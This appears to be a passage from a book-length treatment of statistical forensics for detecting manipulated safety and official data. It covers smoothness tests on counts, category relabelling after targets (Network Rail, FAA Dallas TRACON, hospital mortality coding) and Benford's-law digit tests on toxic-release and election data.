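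Statisticians who reviewed the work disagreed. David Spiegelhalter of Cambridge reran the analysis for an unofficial tribunal on organ harvesting, and his results matched exactly (Medical Xpress, 2019). He called the agreement with a quadratic remarkable, but warned that it could be a coincidence and that it was hard to quantify how surprising it was (The Canberra Times, *Study accuses China of fiddling data on organ transplants*). Jack Kalbfleisch, a biostatistician at the University of Michigan, found the Chinese data plausible in a review for The Transplantation Society, an international association of transplant specialists. He told Cooper (2020), in *At what price?*, that a bold manipulation scheme was harder to believe. The society's committee on China then rejected the claim of falsification.

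Wang Haibo, who runs China's organ allocation system, replied at a conference in December 2019. According to *Chinese officials rebuke journal organ donation data accusation* (Zhao, 2019), he showed that data from the United States, Brazil and Iran also fitted such an equation, and said any country's data would. This does not explain why China's fit was so much closer. He also said that different four-year periods of the Chinese data gave different equations, whereas a formula should always give the same one. That would be a good objection if the totals followed the formula exactly, but if someone had altered the numbers slightly to make them look natural, four years would be too few to recover the original equation.

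### Clustering can hide smoothing

Injury counts vary more when a single accident can injure several people. If every accident at a plant injures four people, the variance of the injury count is four times its mean, so an average of 40 injuries a month gives a variance of 160. A manager could smooth these figures until the variance fell to 40, and D would then be 11, the value the analyst expects from honest Poisson data.

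The remedy is to compare the series with others that have similar clustering. Roukema (2020), in *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts*, did this for 78 countries. He estimated each day's expected count from the median of the two days before and the two days after, which removes most of the trend. He then estimated the cluster size that best explained the remaining variation. A size of 1 means Poisson variation, and a size below 1 means the counts are too smooth.

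Counts in most countries varied far more than a Poisson distribution would predict. The cluster size was over 600 for the United States and Brazil. Roukema attributes this mainly to regional offices that report in batches. In his hypothetical example, about ten of 100 regions report 600 infections each on a typical day. If between 7 and 13 regions report, the national count ranges from 4,200 to 7,800. Poisson variation around 6,000 would usually keep it between 5,923 and 6,077.

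Over the whole period, Russia had a cluster size of 7.2 and Turkey 6.5, so neither country's counts were too smooth by the Poisson standard. But other countries with more than two million infections typically had values above 100. Russia and Turkey would have needed unusually few outbreaks and unusually steady reporting to produce such low values honestly.

Differences in administration could still explain some of this, because a country with one central register should have smoother data than a federation with dozens. Roukema also found that countries with less press freedom tended to have smoother counts. But the relationship was weak, and mainland China, with very little press freedom, had a cluster size of 80.

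### Honest reasons for low variation

*Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data* (2020) argues that low variation suggests manipulated data because governments have no reason to add noise. But organisations can remove noise for ordinary reasons.

A moving average can make reported counts look smoother. If a plant publishes the average of the latest three months, the variance falls from 40 to about 13, and consecutive figures are similar because they share two months of data. An analyst can undo this by subtracting each average from the next and multiplying by three, which gives the newest month's count minus the count for the month that dropped out. If the monthly counts are independent and honestly reported, with a mean of 40, these differences should have a variance of about 80.

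Limited processing capacity can also make counts smooth. If a safety office can process only 40 reports a month, it will record about 40 every month while it has a backlog, however many accidents happen. An analyst can check for this by recounting the accidents by the date they happened and asking the office how many reports were waiting at the end of each month. If limited capacity is the cause, the backlog should grow after a month with many accidents, and the recorded count should fall below 40 when the office has caught up.

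Scheduled inspections can produce smooth counts because their number is fixed and each one is likely to find a fault. If inspectors make 50 visits a month and each has an 80% chance of finding a fault, the mean is 40 but the variance is only 50 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8. The invented series with a variance of 6 would then be ordinary, since replacing the Poisson variance of 40 with 8 gives a D of 8.25 on 11 degrees of freedom. The analyst therefore needs the number of inspections as well as the number of faults.

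A fixed quota can remove all variation from a count. An inspectorate that has to make 40 visits every month may honestly report 40 visits every month. If so, the written quota should match the count, and the count should change when the quota does. However, a quota for visits cannot explain why inspectors find the same number of accidents every month.

### Totals that keep landing on the target

In an invented example, a plant is allowed at most 40 accidents a month. Staff stay within the limit by reporting every accident above 40 with a date in the following month.

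| Month | Accidents that happened | Moved in from last month | Reported | Moved to next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 33 | 4 | 37 | 0 |
| 3 | 47 | 0 | 40 | 7 |
| 4 | 36 | 7 | 40 | 3 |
| 5 | 41 | 3 | 40 | 4 |
| 6 | 35 | 4 | 39 | 0 |

The true counts give a D of 3.9 on five degrees of freedom, which is ordinary. The reported counts give 0.19, and chance would produce a value that low only about 7 times in 10,000. A plant that averaged 30 accidents a month could honestly stay within the limit about 97% of the time, but its monthly totals would range from about 20 to 40 instead of clustering near the limit.

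The six-month total is 236 in both columns, because each accident that leaves one month enters the next. Over a longer period, only the accidents moved in at the start and out at the end change the total. The analyst should therefore repeat the test on quarterly or yearly totals. If the monthly counts are too smooth but the longer totals vary normally, staff probably moved events between months. If the longer totals are also too smooth, staff may have invented them, or a quota may set them.

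When Kobak tested weekly Covid deaths in blocks of ten weeks, only Belarus and Nicaragua failed in at least five blocks. The other countries may have redistributed deaths within each week, as he suggested. But a pandemic can also grow a lot in ten weeks, which could hide smoothing in the weekly totals. Nicaragua had reported exactly one death every week since the start of 2021. If ten deaths fell at random over ten weeks, the chance of exactly one in each week would be about 4 in 10,000.

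A plant could also stay within the limit by stopping dangerous work late in the month, much as Chinese officials could close mines near the end of the year. Hospital records would then show fewer injuries too. If staff had only changed the dates of accidents on paper, hospital records would still show the true dates.

The target can also be unofficial, such as a round number that officials do not want to exceed. Roukema found that India's daily infections stayed just under 10,000 for several days in June 2020, with almost no variation. Belarus had a similar ceiling at 1,000 and Albania at 300. He found these periods by searching for the smoothest week or month in each country. Some are likely to be smooth by chance, so he regards the periods as reasons to investigate further.

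A ratio can be steered just as a total can. Robertson and colleagues saved updates from the website of China's Red Cross, which published running totals of organ donors and transplanted organs. The ratio of organs to donors usually stayed close to 2.75, but by 10 March 2016 it had fallen to 2.67. The next update, ten days later, added 30 donors and 640 organs, an impossible 21 organs per donor, and brought the ratio back to 2.75. In December 2016, when the ratio had risen to 2.79, an update added 93 donors and subtracted 34 organs, which lowered it to 2.76.

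Robertson and colleagues believe someone was adjusting the figures to maintain the ratio. Late paperwork could also produce the March jump. If staff recorded donors promptly but organs late, the ratio would drift down, then return to its true average once they recorded the missing organs. Robertson and colleagues reject this explanation because Chinese rules required hospitals to allocate every organ through the national system, but this does not mean the Red Cross updated its website promptly. The dates of the 640 transplants would help settle the question, since most of them should be before 10 March if there was a backlog.

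## What does a shift between categories after a target change show?

Staff who cannot change an accident's date may still be able to change its category. If a target covers only serious accidents, recording a serious accident as moderate improves the figure but keeps the accident in the data. An analyst can therefore look for it in the moderate category.

### Shares and totals

In an invented example, a company records 1,000 accidents in the year before it gets a target for serious accidents. The table shows two ways serious accidents could fall from 200 to 140 the following year.

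| Class | Before the target | After, if staff relabelled 60 accidents | After, if 60 serious accidents did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Moderate | 300 | 360 | 300 |
| Minor | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 |

If staff relabelled accidents, the category share of serious ones fell from 20% to 14%. The usual test divides the difference between two shares by its standard error:

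z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the two totals, and p is the share in both years combined, 17%. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so z is about 3.6. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 times in 10,000.

This test alone cannot distinguish relabelling from prevention. If the company really prevented 60 serious accidents, the serious share would also fall, to 14.9%, with a z of 3.0. The moderate share would rise from 30% to 31.9% without any increase in moderate accidents, because the shares must add up to 100%. The analyst also needs the counts, since relabelling adds 60 accidents to the moderate class and prevention adds none.

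The total number of accidents is a weak check. A fall from 1,000 to 940 gives a z of only 1.4, because chance alone typically moves the difference between two totals of this size by about 44. Counting only serious and moderate accidents removes the random variation in minor ones. That count falls from 500 to 440 (z = 2.0) if the company prevented accidents, and stays at 500 if staff relabelled them.

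The total must also include every category to which staff could assign an accident. If staff label 60 serious accidents "not work-related" and the company publishes only work-related ones, the published total falls from 1,000 to 940, just as it would if the company had prevented those 60 accidents.

An analyst can also mistake a real improvement for relabelling. Better helmets might make 60 injuries moderate instead of serious, which would leave the total at 1,000. To distinguish the two, the analyst needs a measure of harm that does not depend on the label, such as days off work. Suppose serious injuries cost 30 days on average and moderate ones 10, so the company loses 9,000 days in the first year. If staff relabel 60 serious injuries of 20 days each, the average rises to about 34 days in the serious class and about 12 in the moderate class, but the company still loses 9,000 days. If helmets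 reduce those 60 injuries to 10 days each, it loses 8,400.

### Level and slope

A comparison of two years can mistake an old trend for an effect of the target. If the serious share had already been falling by two points a year, two points of the six-point drop need no further explanation. An interrupted time series separates the trend from the change by using many periods before and after the target:

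yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the serious share in month t, T is the month when the target begins, and Dₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. β₀ sets the starting level, β₁ is the slope before the target, β₂ is the jump in level when it begins, β₃ is the change in slope afterwards, and eₜ is random variation. Suppose the share was falling by 0.1 percentage points a month and was on course to reach 20% in the month the target began. If it was actually 16% that month and then kept falling at the same rate, β₂ is −4 percentage points and β₃ is zero.

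One would expect a sudden drop if staff started using different labels. Training and new equipment take months to spread, so they are more likely to change the slope. This is only a rough guide, since managers may learn to relabel gradually, and closing one dangerous workshop can lower the level in a day. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so standard errors calculated as if they were independent will make the drop look more certain than it is.

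Something else in the same month may have caused the shift, so the analyst should fit the same model to a comparison group without the target. If the serious share drops by four points at plants with the target and by one point elsewhere, three points remain unexplained. This assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and data from earlier years can help check that assumption.

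A target's effect is hardest to isolate when a government introduces the target and a new definition of "serious" on the same date, because β₂ then combines the effects of both. A comparison group can separate them only if it adopted the new definition without the target. Otherwise, someone has to classify the same events under both definitions. The Auditor General for Wales did something similar before comparing Welsh and English ambulances. According to Bevan and Hamblin, he analysed 471,000 emergency calls and found that Wales would have had only 0.6% more category A calls under the English categories. The analysis compared the official rules but could not show how English control rooms applied them.

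### Minor and major injuries on Britain's railways

Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, had to report two main classes of workforce injury. Major injuries included most fractures and amputations. Lost-time injuries kept a worker from normal duties for more than three consecutive days. The company ranked its contractors in league tables by accident frequency rate, which counts all reportable injuries and deaths per 100,000 hours worked and gives each the same weight.

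Major injuries, such as a broken leg, are harder to hide than lesser ones, such as a strained back, so underreporting should lower the ratio of lost-time injuries to major ones. In April 2010 the rail regulator noticed that this ratio was about one to one, when it normally expected at least two to one. Its concern led to the *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) by RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body. RIDDOR is the set of regulations that requires the injury reports. The review compared the ratio with those in similar industries.

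| Year | Network Rail maintenance and projects | Construction | Extraction and utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 2006/07 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 2007/08 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 2008/09 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 2009/10 | 1.1 | not available | not available |

Network Rail's ratio fell while the other industries' ratios hardly changed. Over the same five years, non-reportable minor injuries rose from about 14 to 18 per major injury. Relabelling injuries as non-reportable would produce this kind of rise.

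Better protective equipment and work practices, which the directors had credited for the falling accident rate, would not normally lower the ratio of lost-time to major injuries. Measures that prevent accidents of every kind should reduce both classes and leave the ratio unchanged, and equipment that makes injuries less severe should raise it by turning some major injuries into lost-time ones. A campaign aimed only at strains and sprains could lower the ratio without gaming, but it would not explain what happened next.

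In mid-2010 Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors again on what they had to report. In the next six four-week periods they recorded 801 minor injuries, close to the 835 in the same part of the previous year. The number they classed as reportable rose from 32 to 82, or from 3.8% to 10.2% of the total (z ≈ 5). In the London North West region the share rose from 2.6% to 17.5%. Injuries are unlikely to have become so much worse so suddenly. The ratio of lost-time to major injuries returned to 2.7.

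RSSB estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries, or 37% to 42% of the true number, went unreported in maintenance and projects over five years. It assumed that the true ratio of lost-time to major injuries was between 2.7 and 3, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Network Rail's corrected figures for the whole company were 523 major and 1,040 lost-time injuries, a ratio of 2.0. A true ratio of 3 would mean that 529 reports were still missing across the company, while construction's ratio of about 2 would mean that almost none were. The rebound in 2010 supports the higher ratio, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive thinks that construction firms underreport too.

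Network Rail's review of five years of records did not settle the matter. It added only 76 lost-time injuries, and Network Rail explained that many records contained too little information and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved. The review also added 75 major injuries, which exposes a weakness in the ratio test. The test relies on major injuries being reported reliably, so a company that hides both kinds of injury in the same proportion will still have a normal ratio.

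RSSB concluded from interviews and other evidence that most of the underreporting was deliberate, though it found no sign that directors had ordered it or that bonuses were a significant cause. Some of the underreporting came from a badly designed form. The form had a field for the number of days the injured person had lost, and the database marked the injury as reportable only if that number was more than three. If a track worker returned the next day but could do only light duties for a week, the injury should have counted as reportable, but it was not marked that way. Network Rail was also encouraging injured staff to return early, so this flaw could have lowered the ratio without anyone intending it.

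### Controllers' errors blamed on pilots

When two aircraft come too close, American air traffic managers decide who was responsible. They record an operational error if it was the controller, a pilot deviation if it was the pilot, and both if they share responsibility. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs the controllers, had a goal of reducing operational errors.

After whistleblowers complained about the radar facility that guides aircraft to and from Dallas–Fort Worth airport, investigators replayed its radar and voice recordings. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) concluded that managers had misclassified 62 incidents between November 2005 and July 2007 in which a controller was at fault. The office's later audit, *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational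 Errors* (2009), reports that managers had labelled 39 of them as pilot deviations and 23 as "non-events", meaning that the aircraft had supposedly stayed far enough apart. A total of all close encounters would still include the 39 but omit the 23, so it would understate how often aircraft came too close.

The investigators also compared Dallas with similar facilities. From March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations that Dallas reported should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 at the other facilities. If Dallas had misclassified events at the same rate as the others, the chance of eight or more misclassifications would be below one in 100,000.

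A difference this large rules out chance, but not incompetence. The evidence of intent came from how managers handled the cases. The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements could differ by up to 300 feet, and managers often chose a sensor that showed enough distance instead of the one the controller had been watching. They also ignored regional safety staff who told them some cases were obvious controller errors. Two managers said they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The investigators could not identify a specific motive. Pay was an unlikely motive because raises depended on 30 national targets that a single facility could hardly affect.

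Three years earlier, the same office had found that managers at Dallas were failing to investigate suspected errors properly. This time they did investigate, but misclassified the results. An analyst who tracked only the number of investigations would have seen an improvement.

Nobody discovered the Dallas case through statistics. The 25% and 3% figures come from re-examined recordings, and the published category shares might have revealed little. The 39 false pilot deviations amount to about two a month, which is easy to miss in a monthly series. In March 2007, FAA auditors had called the facility's reviews of such incidents "commendable".

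### Palliative care and expected deaths

Relabelling can also improve a ratio through its denominator. A hospital's standardised mortality ratio is

100 × observed deaths / expected deaths

where a statistical model estimates the expected deaths from patients' ages, diagnoses and other recorded characteristics. Some versions treat palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of seriously ill and often dying patients, as a sign that a patient was likely to die. If staff record palliative care for more patients, expected deaths rise and the ratio falls, although just as many people die.

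For example, a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 deaths and 1,000 expected deaths, so its ratio is 100. Staff then add the palliative code to 500 patients, and the model raises each patient's predicted risk of death from 10% to 40%. Expected deaths increase by 150, and the ratio drops to 87.

The share of palliative codes may rise honestly, because hospitals provide more of this care or document it better. *Palliative Care for Hospitalized Patients With Stroke*, a study of American records from 2010 to 2012, warns that the increase it observed could reflect more coding rather than more care. However, the code was more common in the kinds of hospital and region where specialist palliative services were available. The code did not affect payment, so the increase is an example of ambiguous coding and not evidence of gaming.

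Plotting observed and expected deaths separately helps explain a change in a mortality ratio. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, did this for an English hospital trust whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Observed deaths were stable, so the rise came from a fall in expected deaths. An investigator should therefore check how staff recorded patients' illnesses before asking whether care had become worse.

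*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) found that an adjusted mortality index fell by 24%, from 112 to 85. Admissions rose by 8% and deaths fell by 5%, so deaths per admission fell by only 12%. The rest of the improvement must come from expected deaths per admission, which rose by about 16%. The index cannot show whether patients were actually older and sicker or hospitals recorded their illnesses more fully.

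### Mislabelling without a shift

If staff used favourable labels before the target began, a time series will show no change, but an analyst can still compare organisations. English ambulance trusts decided locally which calls belonged in category A, which had the eight-minute target. The share of calls they put there varied fivefold between trusts, and the variation lasted from 2001 to 2005. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that trusts must have been making consistently different judgements about what was life-threatening.

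Different judgements about a call's category are not necessarily dishonest. But staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected a response within eight minutes, or changed the category after the job was done. The Commission for Health Improvement found hard evidence of this at only one trust, which then stopped. Evidence of reclassification was far less common than evidence of altered response times, perhaps because reclassification was harder to prove. The Department of Health's 2006 audit also found cases of reclassification.

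The inspectors could have run a sharper test by calculating the share of calls in category A separately for each response time. Crews try to reach the most urgent patients first, so this share should fall smoothly as response times get longer. If 40% of calls answered in just under eight minutes were in category A, but only 25% of those answered in just over eight, the sudden drop would suggest that staff had downgraded late calls. A trust that applied a generous or strict definition to every call would show no such drop.

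American medical device reports also put some deaths in the wrong category. *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents* says a report to the FDA should be labelled "death" if the device may have caused or contributed to a death, or if the cause is unknown. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an earlier analysis that found nearly a quarter of device-related deaths under "injury", "malfunction" or "other".

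Such misfiling barely shows in category shares, because the FDA receives over a million device reports a year and a few thousand deaths make little difference to the much larger classes for injuries and malfunctions. Detecting it requires reading the event descriptions. Manufacturers have a reason to avoid the word "death", but a wrong label can also make a device look worse. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* discusses reports on devices that use machine learning, and only two of those reports were labelled "death". Both concerned users of the same blood glucose monitor, and both written accounts stated that the device had nothing to do with the death.

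### Better training, or better labels?

Category shares can also change because staff have become better at classifying events. Suppose nurses learn to judge urgency more accurately and stop classing moderate cases as serious. The serious class shrinks and the moderate class grows by the same number. Even a measure such as days off work cannot distinguish this from gaming, because relabelling leaves it unchanged whether the new labels are right or wrong.

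The dates of the training and the target may help show which one caused the shift, but organisations often train staff because a target is coming. The direction of the mistakes is more informative. Poorly trained staff should make some mistakes that worsen the figures and some that improve them, and training should reduce both. If only the mistakes that worsen the figures disappear, the training may have taught staff how to meet the target.

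Outsiders can find the mistakes by reclassifying a random sample of records without knowing the original labels or whether the target applied at the time. The sample needs to include records from both classes and both years. In the invented company, their results would differ as follows.

| Explanation | "Serious" records before the target that were really moderate | "Moderate" records after the target that were really serious |
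|---|---|---|
| Staff relabelled serious accidents | Few | About 60 of 360 |
| Training corrected old mistakes | About 60 of 200 | Few |
| Helmets made injuries milder | Few | Few |

A sample of 120 "moderate" records from the year after the target is enough to distinguish these explanations. The outsiders should find about 20 serious accidents in it if staff relabelled them, and hardly any if training or helmets explain the shift.

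The Office of Inspector General used this method to check whether other air traffic facilities were misclassifying operational errors as pilot deviations, as Dallas had. It chose 13 facilities at random and examined a sample of 166 pilot deviations from them. Only one should have been classified as an operational error. The office estimated that managers outside Dallas had misclassified between one and seven of 484 pilot deviations in the 2007 fiscal year, and concluded that the problem was not systemic.

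This is good evidence about the usual practice, but weaker evidence that no other facility was as bad as Dallas. The 13 facilities came from a list of 63. If two others on the list had been as bad as Dallas and each facility was equally likely to be chosen, the sample would have missed both about 63% of the time. Auditors could use unusual category shares to choose facilities to add to a random sample. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the earlier investigation, which found 14 misclassified pilot deviations outside Dallas in less than five months. The two reviews may have counted different events or applied the definition differently.

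Re-coding also depends on what the records contain, however careful the outsider is. In four of the pilot deviations, the auditors could not tell whether a controller had contributed, because the radar data no longer existed. The FAA kept such data for only 15 days at some facilities and 45 at others. At Network Rail, an outsider could not tell whether an injury was reportable from a file that gave the number of days lost but did not mention light duties.

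Outside reviewers can also misclassify records. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents* relied on a single reviewer to correct the codes on device reports, and it lists the lack of independent validation among its limitations. At least two people should classify each record separately. If they disagree on 10% of records, a finding that 5% of the company's labels are wrong means little unless nearly all of the company's errors favour the target.

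## What can the digits of reported numbers show?

A digit test compares how often each first or last digit appears in reported numbers with the frequencies expected of honest data. Someone who invents a figure, rather than relabeling a real accident, has to make up every digit, and the invented digits may occur in different proportions from real ones.

### Benford's law

In many honest data sets, small first digits are much more common than large ones. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in 1881, when he saw that the early pages of logarithm tables were more worn than the later ones. Frank Benford rediscovered the pattern in 1938. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

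P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth produces these shares. In an invented example, a factory's emissions of a pollutant start at 100 tonnes a year and grow by 10% annually. The annual figure begins with 1 for the first 7.3 years, until emissions reach 200 tonnes. Growing from 200 to 300 tonnes takes 4.3 years, and growing from 900 to 1,000 takes only 1.1. Emissions take 24.2 years to grow from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, and the figure begins with 1 for 30.1% of that time.

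On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the stretch from 1 to 2 is much wider than the stretch from 8 to 9. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* explains that the law holds if the logarithms of the values are evenly spread. Values that cover several powers of ten, such as 10 to 100,000, often come close to this. Switching from tonnes to pounds moves every value the same distance along the scale, so the digit shares stay the same.

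Many safety indicators cover too narrow a range for first-digit tests. If hospitals report percentages near a 95% target, almost every figure begins with 9. A plant that has two or three accidents a month will rarely report a number that begins with 8. Readings confined near a legal limit are also unsuitable. In Gujarat, where the limit for smoke was 150 milligrams, every reading between 75% and 100% of the limit began with 1, whether or not it was true. Spill volumes and chemical releases from plants of very different sizes are better suited to these tests.

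Data that are expected to fit Benford's law often depart from it. *Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Scott and Fasli tested 230 data sets from the internet that they had chosen because they expected a good fit. Only 29 conformed at the 5% significance level. The sets averaged about 2,200 numbers, enough for a test to reject the law over small departures, so some of the failures may have been slight. But a regulator using the same test would have flagged all 201 sets that failed.

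### Toxic releases in the United States

American factories report their releases of each listed toxic chemical to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The figures are hard to verify, and a plant that reports less may avoid trouble with regulators. Reported emissions fell by 48% during the 1990s, according to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023).

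De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared readings of 12 air pollutants from more than 5,000 EPA monitors with the reports of plants within 50 kilometres of them. The large drops that firms reported did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings.

De Marchi and Hamilton also compared the first digits of the monitor readings, which plants did not control, with those of the plants' own reports. If each larger first digit was rarer than the last in a chemical's monitor readings, they expected a similar pattern in the plants' reports for that chemical. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, so they concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

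Using the monitors as a guide is better than assuming that Benford's law applies, but the comparison is imperfect. A monitor measures the concentration of a chemical in the air, which depends on wind and every nearby source, whereas a plant reports the quantity it emits in a year. Inaccurate reports may also be honest. If many plants estimated their emissions with the same rough formula, the same digits could recur.

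A digit test can also miss large-scale underreporting. If every plant reported exactly half of what it released, the digits would change as if the units had changed, and the reports would fit Benford's law as well as before. The comparison with measured concentrations could detect this, so it is the stronger part of the study.

*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data* reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2024. It examined total releases at 7,684 sites, with values from one pound to 886 million pounds. It measured the fit by the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average gap between the observed and expected shares of the nine digits. On a scale devised by the accounting researcher Mark Nigrini, a MAD below 0.006 means close conformity, up to 0.012 means acceptable conformity, and up to 0.015 means marginal conformity. The sites had a MAD of 0.00345, which the study took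 as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread.

That conclusion is too strong. If a tenth of a very large data set were invented numbers with first digits spread evenly from 1 to 9, and the rest followed Benford's law, the MAD would be about 0.006, on the border of close conformity. The study also combined all chemicals, so false reports for lead alone could easily have gone undetected.

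Digits may be more useful for tracking one chemical over time. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used Benford's law to argue that lead reports became more accurate after a rule change in 2001. However, a new rule can change which plants must report, and a wider mix of plants may fit Benford's law better even if no plant reports more honestly. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing only plants that reported both before and after the change.

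### Election returns and false alarms

American courts have admitted evidence based on Benford's law in criminal cases, so false alarms can have serious consequences. Researchers have debated false alarms mainly in elections, where they can compare the results of a digit test with the findings of other investigations.

Polling districts often have similar numbers of voters, so the first digits of their vote counts mostly reflect district size. Election researchers therefore often test second digits, for which Benford's law predicts 12.0% zeros, falling gradually to 8.5% nines. In *Election Forensics*, Mebane applied this test to recent American presidential elections. It flagged votes from some notorious places but found no problem in Florida in 2000, where he knew that distortions had affected many votes. He still considered the test worth taking seriously.

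In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) tested the law on simulated fair and fraudulent contests, and on real elections that other evidence suggested were either full of fraud or largely free of it. They found no pattern to which elections fitted the law, and likened the test's success rate to that of a coin toss.

A test that performs like a coin toss has a false alarm rate equal to its power. If 20 of 100 elections are fraudulent and the test flags half of each kind, it flags 10 fraudulent elections and 40 fair ones. One in five of the flagged elections is then fraudulent, the same proportion as among all 100.

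Mebane objected in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* that the original paper's simulation had no apparent relevance to any actual election. He also argued that the paper added up votes at the wrong level and ignored existing analysis of recent Russian elections. In his view, a second-digit test has to allow for ordinary features of elections such as strategic voting, where people support a second choice to keep out someone they like less. He wrote that whether such a test could detect fraud "remains an open question".

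The two sides therefore agree that if strategic voting can change the digits, a test that compares them only with Benford's frequencies may flag fair elections. *Election Fraud* traces this problem to the assumption that researchers know how digits are distributed without fraud, and that fraud changes this distribution. Analysts of accident reports have to make the same assumption, usually without reports known to be honest to check it against.

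*What the Numbers Say* presents its digit test as a complement to other methods, such as looking for unusual turnout patterns. Turnout is easier to interpret because a polling station cannot honestly report more voters than the register lists.

### Benford's law around a cutoff

In July 2026, Cerqueti and Ventura proposed using Benford's law to find manipulation around a cutoff. Their method uses the nine Benford percentages to divide up the values on each side of the cutoff, but it does not examine the values' digits.

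In a hypothetical spill log with a reporting cutoff at 100 litres, the analyst takes the spills above the cutoff and marks off the nearest 30.1%, then the next 17.6%, and so on to the farthest 4.6%, and does the same below the cutoff. The analyst then divides the nearest slice on each side in the same way, and repeats this as long as the slices match the Benford percentages with a mean absolute deviation (MAD) below 0.006. Each round leaves fewer spills, until there are too few to divide accurately.

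The main test then reflects the slices across the cutoff. Suppose that, of the spills above a 100-litre cutoff and within the final range, the closest 30.1% are between 100 and 108 litres. If the distribution is symmetric, about 30.1% of the spills below the cutoff should be between 92 and 100 litres. For each direction, the test calculates the MAD between the reflected shares and the Benford percentages. A MAD of 0.006 or more counts as asymmetry. A companion measure compares how far from the cutoff the matching slices end.

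Cerqueti and Ventura recommend their method as a complement to McCrary's density test. They say it does not require choosing a bandwidth and can show which side of the cutoff is unusual. They chose the Benford percentages because they regard the law as a natural one, but the method does not require the data to follow it. The analyst could just as well cut each side into nine equal slices, so the fact that the law describes real first digits well is little reason to use it here.

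The method also doesn't account for how many cases lie on each side, because it calculates the shares on each side separately. If a company hid a third of its spills above 100 litres, regardless of their size, the shares would hardly change. McCrary's test is designed to detect the resulting drop in the number of cases at the cutoff. Conversely, honestly reported figures whose distribution slopes towards or away from the cutoff may look asymmetric in the new test.

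Cerqueti and Ventura's simulation does not settle how well the test detects gaming, because it did not move any values across a cutoff to imitate gaming. They drew perfectly symmetric values centred on zero, used a cutoff slightly to the right to obtain a lopsided range, and tested that range for asymmetry around zero. The test detected this asymmetry on the expected side in 95.3% of 1,000 runs.

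They also applied the method to data on Turkish municipal elections and a Colombian student aid programme. Earlier researchers had used a density test and found no break at the cutoff in either data set, but Cerqueti and Ventura found asymmetry in both with the new method. They see this as a reason for caution, but both results could equally be false alarms, since the paper presents no outside evidence that anyone manipulated the values.

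The thresholds come from Nigrini's scale for digits, which he based on his experience with data sets, according to the 2024 study of toxic releases. A fixed threshold is a problem because MAD tends to be larger in small samples. Cerqueti and Ventura's figures imply a sample of about 69 for one of the Turkish results. Even if the true shares matched the Benford percentages, chance would give samples of that size an average MAD of about 0.028, almost five times the threshold. The actual MAD was 0.050, which was still unusual after Cerqueti and Ventura adjusted for sample size, but only slightly above the level that chance exceeds 1% of the time.

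Cerqueti and Ventura acknowledge that the method needs clearer thresholds. The evidence in their paper is their own simulation and the two applications, with no independent test.

### How people invent numbers

Digit tests assume that people are bad at inventing realistic data. Someone who expects every first digit to be equally common will begin about 11% of numbers with 1, whereas Benford's law predicts 30%. But a person who knows the subject may choose figures of a plausible size, which makes the first digits plausible too. Diekmann summed up his advice on detecting fraudulent scientific data in the title of a 2007 paper, *Not the First Digit!* Someone who decides that an invented spill should be around 3,400 litres has already settled the first digit, so any unusual preference for certain digits is more likely to appear in the later ones.

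In experiments, survey interviewers who invented answers also produced realistic averages but less realistic details. DeMatteis and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which Inciardi had experienced interviewers make up answers to a survey on drug use. In the four questions he analysed, the averages were close to those in real interviews, but the invented answers varied less. In a 2017 experiment by Landrock, 78 interviewers conducted real interviews and then, in a laboratory, invented answers for people whose age, sex and other characteristics they were given. The averages were again realistic, but the relationships between answers were less so.

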